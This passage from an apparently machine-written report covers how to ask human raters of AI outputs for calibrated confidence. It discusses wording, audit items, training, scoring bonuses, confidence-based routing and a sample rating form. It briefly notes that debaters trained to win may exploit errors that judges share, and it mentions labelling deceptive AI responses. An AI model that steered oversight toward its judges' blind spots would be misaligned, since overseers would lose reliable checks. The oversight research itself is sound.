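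Narrowing the group does not solve the problem, because fewer and fewer women belong to it, until only Mrs. X is left.

Raters face the same difficulty. A rater judging a chatbot's answer about the dose of a medicine might be right about 90% of all answers, 80% of medical answers and 65% of answers about doses. Two equally skilled raters who know these rates could write 90 and 65 for the same answer if one considers all answers and the other only answers about doses. The developer would mistake this for a difference in confidence.

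The choice of group may also explain why frequency wording made a difference in Price's experiments but not in the personality experiment by Brenner and colleagues. In Brenner's experiment, people considered the same personality profile under either wording. Price's students had to consider how often they are right when they feel a certain way, which is closer to what the Konstanz students did when they estimated their accuracy at each confidence level. But the experiments differ in other ways too, and nobody seems to have compared the two frequency wordings directly.

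#### Predictions about real projects

Griffin and Buehler (1999), in *Frequency, probability, and prediction*, tested frequency questions on three known errors. One was the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take. Students made predictions about their own real projects, either for each one separately or for how many in a set would turn out as planned.

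Griffin and Buehler asked students for predictions about single projects and about a whole set of projects. When different students answered the two kinds of question, their predictions were about equally optimistic, and neither kind was a good guide to what happened. When the same students answered both, their predictions for the set were more cautious than those for single projects, but still too optimistic. Griffin and Buehler also studied overconfidence in general knowledge and the neglect of base rates, and concluded that predictions about sets were no more accurate than predictions about single cases.

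The results from separate groups suggest that replacing the probability question on a rating form with a frequency question would make little difference. If the form has both questions, the frequency answer will probably be lower. Seeing both may remind raters that things often go wrong, or raters may assume that two questions call for two different answers. The second possibility also casts some doubt on the confidence-frequency effect in Konstanz, where the same students gave both judgments, though it cannot easily explain why the gap there depended on the length of the series.

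These results do not fully agree with Price's, because he found lower figures with the frequency question. His students judged answers they had just given, while Griffin and Buehler's predicted how their projects would go. Price's question also referred explicitly to the students' feeling of certainty. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

*End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025) also found that frequency questions produced lower figures, but not clearly better ones. It examined what probabilities people in Scotland attach to words in avalanche warnings. When asked for a frequency, 54% of the people who use the warnings took "likely" to mean a chance of 50% or less, compared with 18% when they gave a percentage chance and 16% when they rated their certainty from 0 to 100. The frequency answers also varied more, whereas Price had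 found that they varied less. The researchers cautioned that the lower figures might be specific to rare and severe events.

Wording a question as a frequency may lower raters' stated confidence, but there is little evidence that it helps them tell right verdicts from wrong ones. If a developer switches to this wording halfway through a project, average confidence might fall from 80% to 74% because of the change, and the developer could wrongly conclude that the outputs had become harder to judge.

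#### Recalling actual cases

Making people think about specific past cases seems more promising than new wording. *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future* (Friesdorf, 2020) reports six studies on the planning fallacy. In the first two, with 322 participants, people said on average that they usually finished projects slightly later than predicted, but knowing this did not make them less optimistic about their current project. In the other four, with 1,425 participants, some people had to recall how long relevant past projects had taken before predicting how long the current one would take. Their predictions were less optimistically biased in three of the four studies.

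The equivalent for a rater would be to count how many of their earlier verdicts on similar outputs were right. Without feedback on those verdicts, though, the rater can only remember having felt sure.

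## How an oversight protocol should ask for confidence

Besides wording the questions, a developer has to decide which ones go on the form, when raters answer them and how to use the answers.

### What rating forms ask now

Rating forms published in 2026 record doubt in several ways, but rarely as a probability. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), annotators compare two AI responses on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. They explain each choice in two or three sentences, and can answer "I am not sure" on any of these criteria. When they do, the developer loses a judgment that might have been better than a guess.

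The annotators in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) labelled responses as deceptive, non-deceptive or unclear, and rated their confidence in the label as low, medium or high. When the researchers asked AI models for their confidence, they instead used a ten-step scale with a probability range for each step, such as "Probably correct" for 70% to 80%. The annotators also rated how confident each response sounded, which helps separate its tone from the rater's own certainty. Responses they judged deceptive sounded about as confident as the others, at 7.4 against 7.9 out of 10.

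The form in *PADMÉ* shows its three levels of confidence as 0, 50 and 100. Annotators who can't decide between two conversations must still pick one and rate their confidence 0. This records both their choice and their doubt, though the numbers are not probabilities.

When two annotators were both certain about the same pair of conversations, they agreed in 137 of 176 comparisons. If one conversation in each pair really was better, one annotator must have been wrong in each of the other 39. At least 39 of the 352 verdicts given with certainty, or 11%, were therefore wrong, counting a verdict once for each comparison it appears in. The true share may be higher, because annotators who agree can both be wrong.

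*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people whether one response was "much" or "slightly" better than another. When they judged the same pairs again later, they chose the same response in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first said "much" and in 17 of the 29 where they had said "slightly". This difference could be due to chance. Strength of preference also differs from confidence, since someone can be certain that one response is slightly better.

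The guidelines in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026) advise annotators to use their best judgment when unsure. Unless the form also records that they were unsure, their guesses will look the same as their confident verdicts.

Errors in numerical confidence ratings are easier to measure and correct than errors in words like "high", and there is no reason to think that people use such words more accurately. Some studies still avoid numbers. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) asked people to label images and record their uncertainty about each possible label, but did not ask for numerical probabilities because psychologists had found people poorly calibrated.

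### One batch, three error rates

Suppose a rater marks 120 verdicts as "95% sure" and later guesses that 100 of them were right. Experts then check all 120 and find that 90 were right.

| Source | Correct verdicts | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Item confidence | 114 | 6 |
| Count judgment | 100 | 20 |
| Audit | 90 | 30 |

The count is closer to the truth than confidence in individual items but still misses a third of the errors. It takes a few seconds and could help a developer decide whether a batch needs more checking. It is not reliable enough to support a published safety claim, because people's counts have been far too high in some experiments and far too low in others.

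The developer needs audit items to produce a figure that others can rely on. Even then, if a rater gets 90 of 120 correct, the 95% confidence interval for their long-run accuracy on such verdicts runs from about 67% to 82%. *LLM_annotate* (2026), a software package for labelling fictional characters with AI, shows how to report this uncertainty. After a person has reviewed 100 randomly chosen labels, the software displays the result with a range, for example 95% correct with a range of 89% to 98%. The range accounts only for chance in which labels were selected, not for the reviewer's mistakes or things the AI left out.

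Auditing raters' verdicts is also different from estimating how many outputs are faulty. Suppose raters reject 100 of 1,000 outputs. Experts check a random sample from each group and find faults in 80% of the rejected outputs and 5% of the accepted ones. The best estimate is then 80 + 45 = 125 faulty outputs, more than a third of which the raters accepted.

Item confidence is instead useful for choosing which outputs to review again. It cannot help choose among the 120 verdicts in the example because they all have the same confidence.

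#### What relabelling can fix

After the audit, the developer could treat this rater's "95%" as 75%. If nothing else changes, this removes the 20-point overconfidence and lowers the expected Brier score from 0.2275 to 0.1875.

Relabeling a confidence level as 75% does not improve resolution, because resolution depends on which verdicts share a level and relabeling keeps the same verdicts together. If 30 of the next 120 verdicts at that level are wrong, nobody will know which ones, and experts who recheck 40 at random will find about 10 of the errors.

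Relabelling can still help when a developer compares raters. Suppose one rater's verdicts at 95% confidence are right 75% of the time, and another's at 80% confidence are right 85% of the time. Going by the stated figures, the developer would recheck the second rater's verdicts first, but with the corrected figures they would start with the first rater's.

Sinha and Pandey (2026), in *Knowing What You Know*, found much the same limit in an AI model that sorts financial transactions for bookkeepers to check. In random pairs of one prediction that bookkeepers had confirmed and one they had corrected, the model was more confident in the confirmed prediction 66.2% of the time. Recalibrating the model's confidence raised this only to 67.2%. An estimate that also used how often bookkeepers had confirmed earlier predictions, for example for the same vendor, reached 84.5%. To find more errors, a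 developer needs new information about the outputs.

### When to ask for a count

The Konstanz students were more accurate when they estimated how many answers were right at each confidence level than when they gave a single total. A form could therefore ask, "You marked 20 verdicts as 90% sure. How many of them do you think were right?" Answering takes about a minute per batch and gives the developer a provisional correction before audit results arrive.

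This is an inference from studies that used quiz questions and questions about German cities. People who solved logic problems with ChatGPT overestimated their total score, and they might also overestimate the number they got right at each confidence level. The question is also less useful for a level with only two or three verdicts, because in a short series people's estimates of how many they got right move closer to their confidence in individual answers. The form could merge neighbouring levels until each has at least ten verdicts, though ten is a rough guess.

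A batch of about 50 verdicts is reasonable because researchers have tested that length, but nobody has shown that it is best for AI outputs. The annotators in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* typically needed two to five minutes per item. At that rate, 50 outputs take from 1 hour 40 minutes to just over four hours, so a tired rater may give a careless count.

Published studies offer little help in choosing how many items to give each rater. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a review of how researchers report human annotation, found that about 75% of the reports from 2022 to 2025 omit the number of items each annotator handled.

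A batch should also contain only one kind of output, and the developer should explain on the form how they chose the batch, so that raters know what to expect.

### Training raters to be calibrated

Warnings about overconfidence had no effect in Konstanz, but personal feedback does work. In *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), participants judged 200 questions in each of 11 sessions and received detailed feedback after each session. Almost all the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports that the 12 participants' overconfidence fell from 6.3 points to 2.0. Koriat and colleagues thought the speed of the change suggested that people had simply learned to report lower figures.

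The training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern. A developer could therefore keep the training short but would have to repeat it when raters move to a different kind of output.

Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, compared feedback about confidence with teaching about the subject. They showed 84 people slides of artworks and asked how likely each was to come from the later of two periods. Some participants then saw a graph of their own calibration and got a few minutes of advice. Others attended a half-hour lecture on art history, and a control group did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged new slides. These are the results for the hard ones:

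| Training | Overconfidence before (points) | Overconfidence after (points) | % correct before | % correct after | Resolution before | Resolution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on calibration | 18.8 | 10.6 | 56.2 | 58.3 | 0.048 | 0.039 |
| Lecture on art history | 17.6 | 18.4 | 57.0 | 71.4 | 0.054 | 0.092 |
| None | 18.8 | 16.8 | 58.2 | 60.4 | 0.055 | 0.056 |

Feedback lowered people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones, as relabelling does. The lecture improved resolution but left people as overconfident as before, and on the easy slides their overconfidence rose from 4.1 to 11.2 points. If the same holds for raters of AI outputs, a developer who wants them to catch more faults should teach them about the subject and correct their stated confidence by arithmetic.

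Training and relabelling can also interfere with each other. A rater who used to say 95% may say 75% after feedback, and a developer who still applies the old correction would lower a figure the rater has already lowered. The developer should therefore run a new audit after any training.

In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), the closest test to oversight, 241 people predicted other people's incomes from short profiles, without help from AI. One group first made 20 practice predictions. After each one, they saw the correct answer and whether they had been too confident or not confident enough, and at the end they saw a summary of their calibration. In the main task, this group was more accurate and better calibrated than the control group. Yet the control group rated their own confidence as more appropriate than the trained group did, so a developer can't find out which raters are well calibrated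 by asking them.

Kadane and Lichtenstein warned in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (1982) that training people to be calibrated may be misplaced. If people never learn the outcomes, even someone whose probabilities are consistent can expect to be calibrated only when the outcomes are independent. Suppose a rater is 80% sure of having understood a rule that decides all 50 verdicts in a batch. Stating 80% for each verdict is reasonable, but the rater will get either all 50 right or all 50 wrong. Explaining the rule would help this rater more than calibration training.

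### Asking for reasons against a verdict

Koriat and colleagues tested whether people become less overconfident when they write down reasons before stating their confidence. In one experiment, 68 people answered ten general-knowledge questions normally and another ten after listing every reason they could find for and against both possible answers. In a second experiment, people chose an answer and then wrote only one or two reasons.

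| What people wrote | Overconfidence without reasons (points) | Overconfidence with reasons (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All reasons for and against both answers | 9.1 | 2.8 |
| One reason for their own answer | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| One reason against their own answer | 7.4 | 5.2 |
| One reason for and one against | 6.7 | 5.7 |

The full list helped most, but participants had about three minutes per question, and at that rate 120 verdicts would take six hours. Writing one reason against the answer significantly reduced calibration error, although the drop in overconfidence could be due to chance. People found this task hard, and the researchers excluded 11 of the 66 participants in that group because they had written only or mostly reasons in favour of their answers.

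A reason in favour made no difference, presumably because people already think of such reasons. The explanations in *PRIMEAPE* are probably mostly reasons in favour. They may help a developer find careless annotators, but nothing in this experiment suggests that they improve calibration.

The reasons people listed also show a limit of the method. People were more confident in an answer when they listed stronger reasons for it, but their confidence was not correlated with the strength of the reasons for the rejected answer. Writing down objections seems to have made people less confident in general, more than it made them doubt the answers with the strongest objections. Resolution did double in the first experiment, from 0.009 to 0.018, but this could be chance.

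In *Are You Really Sure?*, one group had to name the features of a profile that favoured the opposite prediction and the most likely reason their own prediction could be wrong. They were more accurate and better calibrated than the control group, but found the task more demanding. The benefit therefore extends beyond quizzes, though neither experiment involved AI outputs.

Showing raters other possible answers may not have the same effect. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), 416 people made 35,613 judgments on AI safety tasks and rated their confidence on a five-point scale. In one condition, they saw up to three candidate answers from an AI model, each with a short rationale. When the model's preferred candidate was wrong but another was right, raters who chose one of the candidates picked the right one only 11% of the time on a set of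 questions about deception and 16% of the time on a set about values.

Because of the time it takes, the question about reasons belongs only on outputs where a wrong verdict would be costly.

### Paying for accurate probabilities

A developer can pay raters according to the Brier score on audit items:

bonus = maximum bonus × (1 − (f − d)²)

Suppose the maximum payment is 20 cents per audit item and a rater thinks a verdict has a 75% chance of being right. Saying 75% earns 16.25 cents on average, and saying 95% earns 15.45 cents. Many raters will barely notice the difference, since exaggerating costs them an average of 0.8 cents per item, or 24 cents over 30 items.

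*Are You Really Sure?* tried a simpler method, letting people bet up to ten coins on each prediction. Their accuracy improved, but their calibration error was not reliably lower than the control group's. The researchers suggested that people may not have cared enough about losing coins, because ten coins were worth only five cents.

Another weakness of the design is that the bets need not reflect confidence. Someone with a 60% chance of being right gains two coins on average from a bet of ten and 0.2 coins from a bet of one, so anyone who wants the most coins should bet ten at 60% as well as at 99%. We can't infer much from the result about the Brier bonus, which rewards honest figures.

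In Michael, Mahdi and colleagues' debates, the people judging AI arguments were scored with a rule that rewards honesty, but they were still overconfident near the top of the scale. The study had no comparison group without the rule, so we can't tell whether it helped.

Paying only the best scorer would be a mistake, because a rater who needs an unusually high score to win may do better by exaggerating their confidence and hoping to get lucky. Raters who expect to lose future work if they report low confidence will also report high confidence, whatever the bonus.

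### Correcting confidence with audit items

A developer can measure how often verdicts at each confidence level are right and use that figure in place of the stated one. One rater's results at one level are usually too few for this. If 15 of 20 audit items were right, the standard error is almost 10 points, and with 100 items it is still about 4. One remedy is to combine the rater's results with those of all raters:

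corrected confidence = (rater's correct audit items + m × accuracy of all raters at that level) ÷ (rater's audit items + m)

The number m sets how much weight the general figure gets. Suppose m is 20, a rater got 18 of 20 items right at the 95% confidence level, and raters as a group were right 75% of the time at that level. The rater's corrected confidence is (18 + 0.75 × 20) ÷ (20 + 20) = 82.5%. As the rater completes more audit items, their own record counts for more.

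The audit mainly requires experts' time. If they need 20 minutes per output, 100 audit items take about 33 hours, though many raters can work on the same items. Raters must not be able to recognise the audit items, or they may take extra care with them.

The correction also goes out of date when the model or the mix of outputs changes. Suppose a new model lowers the accuracy of "95%" verdicts from 75% to 60%. The developer could easily miss the drop with 25 new audit items, because the standard error is about 10 points, compared with about 5 points for 100 items. The developer should therefore keep auditing new items, audit more of them after each model change, and calculate separate corrections for random and flagged outputs.

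#### When experts disagree

Developers often settle the answers to audit items by expert vote. If six out of ten experts call a response unsafe, the answer key lists it as "unsafe", and a rater who agrees gets full credit. But the next expert has only about a 60% chance of agreeing. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) shows that standard methods for recalibrating AI models go systematically wrong in such cases if researchers fit them to voted labels. Using one randomly chosen annotator's label per item worked almost as well as using every annotator's label, and it costs much less.

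This advice suits questions without a single right answer, such as whether a joke is offensive. If a response contains a factual error, experts who miss it are mistaken, so a vote or further research gives a better answer key than one randomly chosen expert's opinion.

### Weighting raters and routing outputs

It seems sensible to give well-calibrated raters more influence and send them the doubtful outputs. The protocol first needs a way to identify these raters, and Sinha and Pandey found that their behaviour can be misleading.

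In one accounting dataset, 483 bookkeepers made 541,621 decisions over six months and confirmed the AI model's choice 71% of the time. The researchers inferred confidence from behaviour instead of asking for it, giving high scores to bookkeepers who decided quickly, rarely revised their own decisions and worked consistently. They treated a correction as right if no other bookkeeper later overturned it.

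The researchers analysed each pair of bookkeeper and client separately and split the pairs with few revisions into two groups. In the first group, of 1,211 pairs, 99.2% of corrections survived. In the second, of 577 pairs, only 5.2% survived, although this group scored higher for confident behaviour (76.2 against 70.1). An oversight protocol should therefore check accuracy before rewarding speed or decisiveness.

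The contrast is less impressive than it looks, partly because the researchers formed the groups by whether at least 85% of corrections had survived, which made some difference inevitable. The low figure may also rest on very few corrections. Bookkeepers made about 157,000 corrections in all, and in another analysis at least 98.5% survived at every level of experience. If that analysis covered all the corrections, other bookkeepers overturned at most about 2,400. Even if all of those came from the 577 combinations, that would be only about four overturned corrections per combination.

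Sinha and Pandey also concluded that calibration does not improve with experience, because corrections survived about equally often in a bookkeeper's first week and after the sixteenth. But at least 98.5% survived throughout, so the survival rate had hardly any room to improve. They accept that deliberate feedback might still help.

Each bookkeeper's measured contribution to the system was related only to how many decisions that person had made. The system learned from a majority vote, and removing one voter rarely changes a majority. A developer who combines verdicts by vote may therefore be unable to show that weighting an individual rater helps. Whole groups are easier to assess. Keeping only the better-calibrated group of bookkeepers raised the share of surviving corrections from 98.4% to 99.0%.

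Some older evidence supports using confidence when combining votes. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) describes a 2013 study by Wu and colleagues in which information about annotators' confidence made combined labels more accurate. However, Wu and colleagues calculated the confidence statistically and did not ask the annotators for it. In Carro and colleagues' experiment on AI debates, weighting votes by stated confidence made almost no difference.

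#### Deciding who gets the final say

The evidence on routing is mixed. Jain and colleagues found that choosing between human and AI ratings according to the AI rater's confidence worked better than using either alone, but they tested this only on fact-checking.

Shi and colleagues tested confidence-based routing between human raters and a model on eight datasets. Groups of three raters, voting without assistance, were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's model Sonnet was right on 65.3%. On 12.7% of the questions the raters were right and Sonnet was wrong, so always choosing the right answer when either had it would have given 78.0% accuracy. The researchers tested 260 combinations of data, confidence measure, recalibration method and type of assistance. Even with the best routing rule for each combination, accuracy was on average 0.3 points lower than using only the raters or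 only Sonnet, whichever was more accurate.

One possible reason is that the researchers fitted each rule to several datasets together, then applied it to two new ones as well. A confidence threshold that works for one kind of question may fail for another. Before routing outputs by confidence, a developer should test the rule on the same kind of outputs and keep auditing some of the outputs that skip human review.

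Sinha and Pandey simulated sending bookkeepers only the 20% of transactions on which the model was most likely to be wrong. When the model's own confidence was used to choose those transactions, bookkeepers would not have seen 36.3% of the predictions that needed correcting. Using Sinha and Pandey's better estimate would have reduced that to 29.1%.

### Errors that every rater makes

Averaging several raters' verdicts removes mistakes they make independently, but not mistakes they share when the same faulty output misleads most of them.

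Suppose each rater is right 75% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 84% of the time and a majority of 15 is right 98% of the time. Now suppose that one output in five looks sound but is faulty. Each rater is right on 15% of these and on 90% of the rest, so their average accuracy is still 75%.

| Raters voting | % correct, independent errors | % correct, shared errors | % correct on the misleading outputs |
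|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 75 | 15 |
| 3 | 84 | 79 | 6 |
| 15 | 98 | 80 | Under 1 |

When raters share errors, adding more raters makes the majority vote worse on misleading outputs. Averaging their confidence doesn't help either, since they may all be 95% sure for the same bad reason. Audit items can reveal these errors where agreement between raters can't, but only if experts established the correct verdicts in some other way, such as by running the code or finding the original source.

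AI assistance can make errors more alike. Shi and colleagues found that unassisted groups of raters were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. Groups who saw Sonnet's candidate answers were right on only 20.6% of them, even though their overall accuracy barely changed. The researchers caution that this comparison does not prove the assistance caused the drop. Jain and colleagues found that raters relied too heavily on an AI assistant when they saw its explanation, label and confidence, and trusted it more appropriately when they saw only search results and evidence. Raters should therefore record a verdict and a probability before they see the AI's opinion.

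A second AI model may not be an independent checker. In the same study by Shi and colleagues, Sonnet and Google's Gemini tended to fail on the same questions, with a correlation of 0.60 between their errors. The correlation between people's errors and the models' errors was 0.41.

#### What this means for debate

Debate can reduce shared errors because an opponent has a reason to point out what every judge would otherwise miss. But if developers train the debaters to win, the training may favour arguments that exploit mistakes judges have in common. Judges who are wrong on 2% of ordinary questions could be wrong on most of the questions that decide a debate, if the debaters learn to steer towards that 2%. Adding more judges who make the same mistakes would not correct the decision, and their agreement would make it look better supported.

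Audit items for a debate protocol should come from debates between the trained debaters, because a low error rate on ordinary questions would be weak evidence of a low error rate on the questions that such debaters raise. A protocol could also let the opposing debater overrule a small share of the judge's answers, so that a debater can't win with an argument that relies on a few of the judge's mistakes. Someone would still have to decide how large that share should be, which is hard when nobody knows the correct answers.

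### A sample form

This form is for a batch of 50 outputs that are either acceptable or faulty. The developer mixes in audit items without marking them.

| On the form | Reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before the batch: "These outputs are a random sample of last week's answers." | Raters know what to compare the batch with when they estimate their score. | Inferred from general-knowledge tests |
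| 1. "Is this output acceptable or faulty? Choose one even if you are unsure." | The developer keeps verdicts that are uncertain but better than a guess. | In use with raters of AI outputs, but not compared with an opt-out |
| 2. Only where a mistake would be costly: "What is the best reason to think your verdict is wrong?" | People tend to overlook evidence against their own answer. | Inferred from general-knowledge tests and income predictions |
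| 3. "How likely is your verdict to be right?" 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90%, 95% or 99% | The developer can choose outputs for a second look and compare stated confidence with accuracy. | Tested on people judging AI answers and arguments, with modest results |
| 4. Only if raters get AI advice: questions 1 and 3 again, after the advice | The developer can see whether the advice corrected mistakes or caused them. | Tested on people judging AI answers and arguments |
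| 5. After the batch: "How many of your 50 verdicts were right?" | The developer gets a rough error rate before the audit. | Accurate on selected general-knowledge questions, but much too high among people using ChatGPT |
| 6. "You marked 20 verdicts as 90% sure. How many of them were right?" and the same for other levels | The answers suggest how the rater uses the scale. | Inferred from general-knowledge tests |

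The second question comes before the third because participants in the 1980 experiments wrote their reasons before stating a probability. The fifth comes before the sixth so that raters don't add up their answers for the separate levels.

A developer with little time could leave out the sixth question and ask the second only rarely. Cutting the audit items would be worse, because without them nobody can tell whether the answers to the other questions are too high or too low.
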